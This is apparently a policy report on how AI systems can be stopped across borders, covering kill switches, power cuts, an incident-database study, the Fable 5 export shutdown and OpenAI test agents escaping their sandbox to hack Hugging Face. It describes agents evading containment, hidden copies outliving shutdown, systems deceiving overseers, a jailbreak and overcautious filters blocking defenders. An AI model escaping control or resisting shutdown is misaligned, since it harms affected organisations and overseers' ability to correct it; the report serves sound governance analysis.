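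The bank's best first step is to revoke the agent's access to the payment service. The bank can do this without the provider or the cloud company, and doing so blocks all 400 remaining payments if the agent has no other way to send them. The lack of a single switch may therefore hardly matter for an ordinary fault. It matters much more if the bank refuses to act, misses the fault or doesn't know about every account the agent can use.

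Stopping the program's server also stops the queued payments, but cloud software often restarts a failed program automatically, so the bank would have to turn that feature off too. Chips currently offer much less control over a running agent, because export controls govern only who can acquire them, and off-switches built into chips are still proposals.

Perez does not present the six sites as a complete list. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared repository of software components, so blocking that channel would have been another way to intervene. No law in Perez's survey covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on.

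Brazil suffers the damage but controls none of the six sites. Its authorities could perhaps freeze the accounts that received the money, but the agent could keep paying accounts elsewhere. The authorities would need help from a company in Germany, Singapore or the United States to stop the agent itself. According to Perez, Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and Brazil's own AI bill had passed only the Senate.

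After the Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses cooperated across borders to contain it. But the coalition was voluntary, and one participant later recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". In the payments case, the only company able to stop the program's server could refuse to do so.

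### Narrow and broad stops

Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible stops into "intervention levels", from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch. An intervention owner may be neither the company that developed the AI system nor the one that owns it.

How much a stop disrupts depends on its scope as well as its level. At the network level, someone could block one internet address or disconnect many. At the infrastructure level, they could shut down anything from a single chip to an entire data centre. If one rented machine is at fault, an order to "disconnect the data centre" would also cut off every other customer in the building.

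A narrow stop is not always enough. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that if an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures at once, which takes more coordination.

The bank can stop its faulty agent without shutting down much else, as long as it knows which program is at fault and which passwords it uses. If copies were running on machines the bank didn't know about, revoking one password might not stop them. Officials could then block a whole range of network addresses, but this would interrupt service for innocent customers and might still miss a copy.

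An agent can act faster than people can telephone each other to coordinate a response. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident and is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation could save minutes at the sites OpenAI controls, but a false alarm would also trigger a shutdown before anyone could question it. Automation would not give OpenAI control of a customer's program on another company's server.

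### Cutting the power

Every computer needs electricity, so cutting the power might stop an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and legally.

The paper puts cutting power last among these six responses because it is the most costly and least precise.

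| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer, deployer | The system conceals it, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke passwords | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
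| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

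A power cut becomes relevant only when the other responses fail. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's monitoring against it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent, since a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

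The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. In a threat to civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In one scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. The model's developer can't switch the agent off because the licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control.

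Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power can fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They support the point about backup power with two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

When a power line failed in Virginia on 22 July 2026, data centres across the area disconnected from the grid and switched to their own backup supplies. This cut demand on the grid by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the total, according to PJM, the biggest grid operator in the United States. An engineer who designs such systems explains in Power Magazine that a switch operates in a fraction of a second, batteries take over, and the generators receive a signal to start, so a building can change supplies without interrupting a transaction.

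Backup power can also last long enough for an agent to do a lot more damage. After a similar event in Virginia in 2024, the data centres stayed off the grid for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. To stop the computers, someone would also have to shut off the generators and batteries. That would normally require the cooperation of the data centre's operator, whose refusal may be why officials turned to the grid.

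The grid operator may not have the authority to help either. PJM has proposed an emergency procedure under which data centres would reduce demand or switch to backup generators when electricity runs short. According to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot, PJM acknowledged that it currently has no authority to reduce the power supplied to them and would need others' cooperation. Even if it had that authority, an agent would keep running if its servers switched to generators.

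If private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to compel them is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting off grid power a weak backstop at best. They also find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers the provider's controls in some detail but not the data centre's generators.

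Colgan and colleagues examine only US domestic authority, not international coordination, so their findings are poor evidence of what Singapore's government could do to a data centre on its own territory. But they do suggest that foreign governments shouldn't assume the United States could quickly cut the power to a dangerous system for them. In the payments case, the servers are in Singapore, so American utilities can't cut their power.

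### Copies beyond the developer's control

Most plans for stopping a model assume that its provider runs it. An open-weight model can run without contacting its developer. The developer can delete the original files or change the licence for later versions, but can't turn off a copy in Singapore. Stolen weights create the same problem, and the thief has a strong reason to hide where they are.

If the German bank used an open-weight model, the bank and the cloud company would control both the program and the model, so shutting the system down would depend on Germany and Singapore. Websites that distribute such models could remove the files, which would slow the spread of new copies but not affect existing ones. Perez found no instrument in the survey that applies to these sites.

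Finding every copy is difficult partly because running a model takes far less computing than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text), while running the model takes about two for each token it reads or writes.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The developer could have produced 30 billion such answers with the computing it used for training. At two bytes per weight, the model occupies 200 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight large AI chips. Some frontier models are much bigger, but running one copy still takes a small fraction of the hardware used to train the model.

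Colgan and colleagues point out that far more places can run a system than could have trained it, and that these places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. An inspector who knows every large training centre in the world could still miss a copy in a rented server room. They also warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

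Copies of an AI system can differ in how dangerous they are and how hard they are to find. A single server can run only a limited number of agents at once. An operation that needed thousands of them would use more machines and electricity, and someone would have to supply both. Shutting down the large sites could therefore limit the damage, even if a few copies survived on smaller ones.

### How to stop without causing harm

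Stopping a system abruptly can itself be dangerous. Perez compares an AI agent to a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. If operators cut the power, they may cause the explosion or toxic leak they were trying to prevent, so they follow a planned sequence that brings the plant to a defined safe state. Machinery standards also distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, in which the machine winds down before losing power.

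The EU's AI Act leaves "safe state" undefined, and no instrument in Perez's survey explains how an agent would reach one. For the payments agent, a reasonable definition might be that no more money can leave, the 100 queued payments are on hold, and the bank has a complete record of the 600 that went through. Staff could get there in four steps:

1. Revoke the agent's access to the payment service.
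2. Freeze the queue and any tasks the agent has scheduled for later.
3. Copy the records to somewhere the agent can't alter them.
4. Shut down the program and block automatic restarts.

If someone cut the power first, the bank might lose the record of which payments had gone through, and the program could send some of them twice when it restarted. But an agent with another route to the money could use that route while staff were copying records. In an emergency, the bank might reasonably accept losing some records to stop the agent sooner.

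The harm can be much greater when an agent does work that other people depend on. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. A utility that no longer has enough staff to do an agent's job may have to choose between a faulty agent and no service.

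Shutting down many data centres at once could also disturb the electricity grid. In the Virginia event, the sudden fall in demand caused large swings in voltage and frequency. PJM's operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability. But that was an accident that lasted only moments. Officials planning a deliberate shutdown could warn the grid operator and disconnect the sites in stages, though each stage would give the agent more time.

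Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even when building one is easy, because a shutdown carries operational and competitive costs. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies need to decide in advance how they will respond. A bank that had already decided who could stop its agent, and how staff would make payments without it, would have less reason to delay a shutdown.

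Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption. A hospital would have to be able to triage patients and a bank to authorise payments, but other services could be restored later. This would make it easier to order a stop, although keeping trained staff and backup systems ready would cost money even in years when nobody needed them.

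Perez also proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible. If the bank held each payment for two hours and the agent sent 200 an hour, staff who noticed the fault after three hours could still cancel 400 of the 600 payments. But correct payments would also arrive two hours late. Perez would therefore limit the delay to actions whose potential harm justifies it, and make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

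## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped?

The fullest record of how people have stopped AI systems is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme, and the language models Claude and Codex coded the other 1,400 from the same news reports. Perez dropped 187 of those 1,400 because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

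The 80% that nobody stopped comes to 972 incidents. An apology, a later patch or a lawsuit did not count as a stop. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
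| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft itself decided to take its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its launch, because of its racist posts. A California agency suspended the driverless-testing permit of the company Pony.ai in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch, were the rarest type of shutdown.

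It is hard to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study doesn't count this as a stop. It does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. Stops that prevented any harm are also less likely to appear in the database, because it collects things that went wrong. The true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops is probably below 80%.

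### Missing powers and missing switches

For each incident, Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system. Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126.

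For AI agents the pattern is the opposite, with five legal gaps and 30 technical ones. But the study also counts machines that move around as agents. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents like the bank's. A car may lack a sensor that recognises a hazard in time, but knowing that is little help in working out how to stop a payments program. Agents were also stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that did not act on their own, and we cannot tell why from the data.

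The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.32 on feasibility. The study has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps because it recorded that split only after resolving the disagreements. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

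In 249 of the 506 cases coded as legal gaps, both models cited the same coding rule. It required coders to record a legal gap when the harm came from deepfakes or similar AI-generated material spreading on platforms, on the reasoning that the main things missing were a duty to take the material down and a remedy that worked across borders. Without those 249 cases, legal gaps would still outnumber technical ones by 257 to 126. But Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such material in advance, so a reader could reasonably call the gap technical. Recoding them all that way would put technical gaps ahead by 375 to 257.

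The 506 cases are therefore weak evidence that the law lacks cross-border remedies, since the rule classified about half of them on that assumption. The result for agents doesn't have this problem, because their gaps were mostly technical even though the rule makes cases more likely to be classified as legal.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped or corrected. A driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. The data ends in May 2026, just before two incidents involving far more capable systems.

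### How one letter took two models offline worldwide

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened users' requests and blocked any that looked like hacking.

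Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way round some of a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

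*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) includes two differing accounts of 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Axios also reports that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

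The formal directive came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

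The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A narrower control would have kept the models running for Americans, and Anthropic had one for Mythos, which went to named organisations. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a single foreign telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly did so.

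Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had ended without a deal. Access then came back in three steps:

1. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
2. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
3. On 1 July, nineteen days after the order, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

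Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce.

### The arguments over the directive

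Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that they restricted only Anthropic because no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos. Their concerns went beyond the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also collects reports that mention fears of unauthorised Chinese access.

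Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct, claiming it had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said the later order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, had exposed only minor flaws and had led to no known harm. It later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

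Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but some evidence from outside the company supports its position. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Some of the officials involved later came to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading, according to a Times report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The models also returned with the same underlying abilities and a better filter, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those abilities were too dangerous to export. The government may have had better evidence, but it disclosed no specific finding.

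In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the government had made the decision based on its own evaluation of the risks and that it "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

### An export law used as an off-switch

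Congress had passed no law on stopping AI models, so the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. But using one to control who could use an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

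*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds two main weaknesses in the legal case. One rule cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals. The letter also didn't explain which military uses the models would enable.

The other weakness is that using a model may not be an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the model weights. Under the department's 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

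The government could argue that access to a model gradually transfers the technology, because a rival can collect the model's replies in bulk and train a copy on them. The essay counters that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. It concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

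Legion, a litigation-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the statutes allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

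Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked whether models with similar abilities would face the same treatment. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

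The order changed how companies expect the government to behave. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary review of new models. A person familiar with the events told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime."

### How other governments reacted

The British prime minister's office asked the White House to exempt the UK and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The order applied to European governments, companies and research institutions that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, just as it did to the adversaries it was meant to keep out. They lost access without notice and with no date for its return.

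A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports. In France, the member of parliament Philippe Latombe saw the shutdown as proof that Washington was willing to use a kill switch on digital services, and Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting foreigners off from services was becoming normal practice.

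Some governments had begun to reduce their dependence on American technology before June. Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved public-sector infrastructure off Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). After the shutdown, French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the EU's main developer of advanced models. IAPP published a more cautious analysis, which treats the episode as a security problem that needs governance and rejects the idea that it was a kill switch aimed at Europe.

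Both readings leave Europe with an awkward choice. A German bank that moved to a French model would be safer from a mistaken American order but also out of reach of a justified one. Someone in Europe would then need the power and the evidence to stop that model.

### An intrusion stopped by its target

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another. An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp how serious this was. They fixed the faults they knew of and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had got out again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this account, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning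 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the missed warnings.

On 11 July the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Perez cites investigators who say that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents gained access to a limited set of internal data and several of the company's credentials.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the following week, partly with its own AI tools. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but not which model the agents used, who had built that model, or whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight copy.

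When Hugging Face investigated the attack on it, it first asked leading commercial models to analyse the records. Their filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, which slowed the investigation. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. A month earlier, in June, the US government had wanted tighter filters of this kind.

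OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff began to stop the tests. They made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement the next day, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Attribution therefore came nine days after the first entry into Hugging Face's systems and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

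Hugging Face had protected itself, but it had not stopped the agents. Between 13 and 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's own research network. On 9 July they had also entered an application on Modal, another cloud platform, and Hugging Face could not have protected Modal's customer. Only OpenAI could end the tests, and it later isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of new models.

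### An order with worldwide effect and a stop without one

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary gave the order and Anthropic withdrew the models | Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems; OpenAI later ended the tests |
| Legal basis | Export-control law, with no statute on stopping AI | No order; each company acted on its own systems |
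| What they knew | The developer and the model, but no proven harm | The harm, but at first neither the developer nor the model |
| Speed | Under five hours from letter to withdrawal | Days to detect the intrusion, and eight days from entry until OpenAI began to stop the agents |
| Reach | Every user in the world | Hugging Face's systems, until OpenAI acted |

The US government could act within hours because it knew which company to write to. That company was American, ran the models itself and had a lot to lose by refusing. No foreign court or regulator had to agree. If the German bank's agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped that evening, and neither the bank nor the German government would have had any say.

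A better shutdown law would not have helped at first in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which developer to order to shut down its system. Even a minister with every power in the AI Kill Switch Act would have had to wait until the developer was identified. Officials could perhaps have traced the attack through the cloud services it used, but the developer was identified from OpenAI's own records.

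The two companies' restarts also differed. Anthropic's models came back in stages after Commerce Department testers had examined a fix, although nobody had published the conditions for their return in advance. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after repairing specific faults but without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. A rule requiring evidence before a restart might have prevented more harm than a faster off-switch.

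Attribution was also easier in July than it might be next time. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, and OpenAI found the link and came forward. A developer in another country might not look for the link, or might find it and keep quiet, and Hugging Face would have no power to make it check.

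## Can one country's stop order take effect in another?

A state needs three kinds of jurisdiction, or legal power, to stop an AI system. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of its courts to hear and decide cases. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance through official acts, such as searching an office, seizing a server or collecting a fine.

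A state can often make rules about conduct abroad and judge people who live there, but it ordinarily cannot enforce those rules or judgments there unless the other state consents. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which France objected when Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could apply its own criminal law, but added that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom allows it. Turkey did not need to act abroad because the officer had sailed on to Constantinople, where the police could arrest him.

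In the payments case, the provider is American, the bank is German and the servers are in Singapore. Germany could pass a law covering the servers, and a German court might rule that the cloud company had broken it. But German police would need Singapore's consent to enter the data centre and turn the servers off. Without this rule, any government could close a foreign data centre it disliked. Lawyers disagree about whether the police would also need consent to log in from Berlin and stop the program remotely, but Singapore could well object.

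### How states extend their reach

States usually get round this limit by putting pressure on something within their own borders. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the EU's AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU.

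The scope of that last rule is unclear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that a recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that it is used there. Suppose a Brazilian firm's AI system writes a credit report for a local customer, who forwards it to a lender in Munich. The article's wording would cover the firm, but the recital's would not. Only the article is binding, though a court might use the recital to interpret it narrowly.

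The act also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, and the AI Office can contact it instead of the provider. But the representative doesn't control the model, and it must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the act, so the AI Office could lose its local contact when it needs one. Providers of open-weight models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

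Most large companies care more about losing European customers than about any representative. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. She notes that refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine. Other governments can push back, though. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

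Local staff and assets make an order harder to ignore, but collecting money can still take years. In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google over its licensing terms for Android phones and gave it 90 days to change them. Google announced new terms that October but fought the fine for years. Euronews' *EU Court of Justice upholds Google’s record €4.1 billion fine* (2026) reports that the EU's highest court upheld €4.1 billion of it in July 2026. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million because a court must confirm each fine first, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The Android case is encouraging for shutdown orders, since Google changed its conduct years before it had to pay.

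Export controls limit what a company can buy rather than where it can sell. The United States claims control over some foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. In 2020 it applied this claim to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within months, even though it made the chips in Taiwan. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic didn't need to rely on such a claim, because Anthropic was an American company.

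### Two rulings on worldwide orders

Courts have had to decide whether an order to a company under their jurisdiction can also cover what it does in other countries. The leading cases are about search results, not AI.

In *Google v. Equustek*, a former distributor of the Canadian manufacturer Equustek was passing off Equustek's products as its own. The distributor ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of the distributor's web pages from google.ca, but the distributor moved its goods to new pages. A court then ordered Google to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two.

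The majority reasoned that the harm was happening online and globally, so only a global order would prevent it. Google had done nothing wrong, but buyers found the distributor through its search engine. If obeying would break another country's law, Google could ask the Canadian court to change the order. The dissenting judges doubted that the order would work, since buyers could find the websites in other ways.

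Google instead went to a federal court in California, which ruled within months that the order was unenforceable in the United States. But that ruling did not forbid Google to obey the order, so in 2018 the court in British Columbia left it in place, and Google remained bound by it under Canadian law.

The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* in 2019. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 because it removed certain search results about people from its European sites but not from its other sites. The court held that EU law required removal across the EU but not worldwide, along with measures to prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from finding the results on other versions of Google. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

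A worldwide order like the one in *Equustek* would be more useful against a dangerous agent than an order limited to Europe. A search result does its harm where someone reads it, so blocking it in Europe prevents the harm there. But an agent in Singapore can attack a German hospital without having any European users, so the hospital would be no safer if the provider stopped serving customers in the EU. A German court could order the provider to stop the agent everywhere and enforce this through the provider's German assets, if it has any. *Equustek* also supports orders to a company, such as a cloud company, that isn't at fault but controls something the wrongdoer needs.

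A worldwide order has drawbacks for people in other countries, though. If German courts can stop a model in Brazil, Brazilian courts can presumably stop one in Germany, and a government might use this power against a chatbot that criticises it.

### An order to a provider with no presence in Europe

Suppose a company outside the EU publishes an open-weight model, and the Commission concludes that the model poses an unacceptable systemic risk. The company has no office, staff or money in the EU and has never appointed a representative. The weights are on a website run from a third country. Under article 93, the Commission orders the company to withdraw the model.

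The act probably applies. The European Commission explains that the act's definition of a provider includes those who give a model away, and one of the act's recitals lists direct download as a way to place a model on the market. The company has also broken the act by failing to appoint a representative, but the Commission has few ways to enforce it.

| Who could act | What European authorities could do | What would remain |
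|---|---|---|
| The provider | Order withdrawal and impose a fine | Everything, if the provider ignores the letter |
| The website | Ask it to remove the weights; compel it if it has business in the EU | Existing copies and other websites |
| Internet companies in the EU | Perhaps make them block the website | Access from outside the EU, or through a private network |
| Companies in the EU that use the model | Restrict or ban AI systems built on it, if they break the act | Users outside the EU and hidden copies |

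The act's maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If turnover is €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The Commission would have to collect the fine abroad, where courts traditionally refuse to enforce another state's penalties. The provider could leave it unpaid and accept never opening an office in Europe.

It is uncertain whether authorities could legally block the website. European product-safety law lets national authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website if there is a serious risk and no other effective remedy. But a page of model weights may not count as a product offered for sale.

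The Commission would do better to approach the large companies that connect the model to European users. For example, the EU banned apps that create fake nude images of people in December 2026, and the Commission has begun asking Google, Apple and Meta what part their platforms play in spreading them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Approaching them could make a model harder to find and use in Europe, but it would not stop a copy in the third country from attacking European computers.

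### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Five European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American company, and it didn't pay. It had collected photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, and built a search tool that it sells mainly to police.

| Regulator | Fine | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Still unpaid in April 2025 |
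| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
| France, 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply | No payment reported |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview lost its right to appeal by not objecting; no payment reported |

Four EU regulators have fined Clearview AI nearly €96 million in total. Italy also ordered the company to delete Italians' data, but the data remained on its servers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. Three years after the decision, an Italian commissioner was still working with American authorities just to notify the company of it.

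Clearview has fought the British case, and the courts have dealt mostly with jurisdiction. The company had no UK establishment or customers, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal*. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that British data protection law did not cover Clearview's activities, partly because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It left the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

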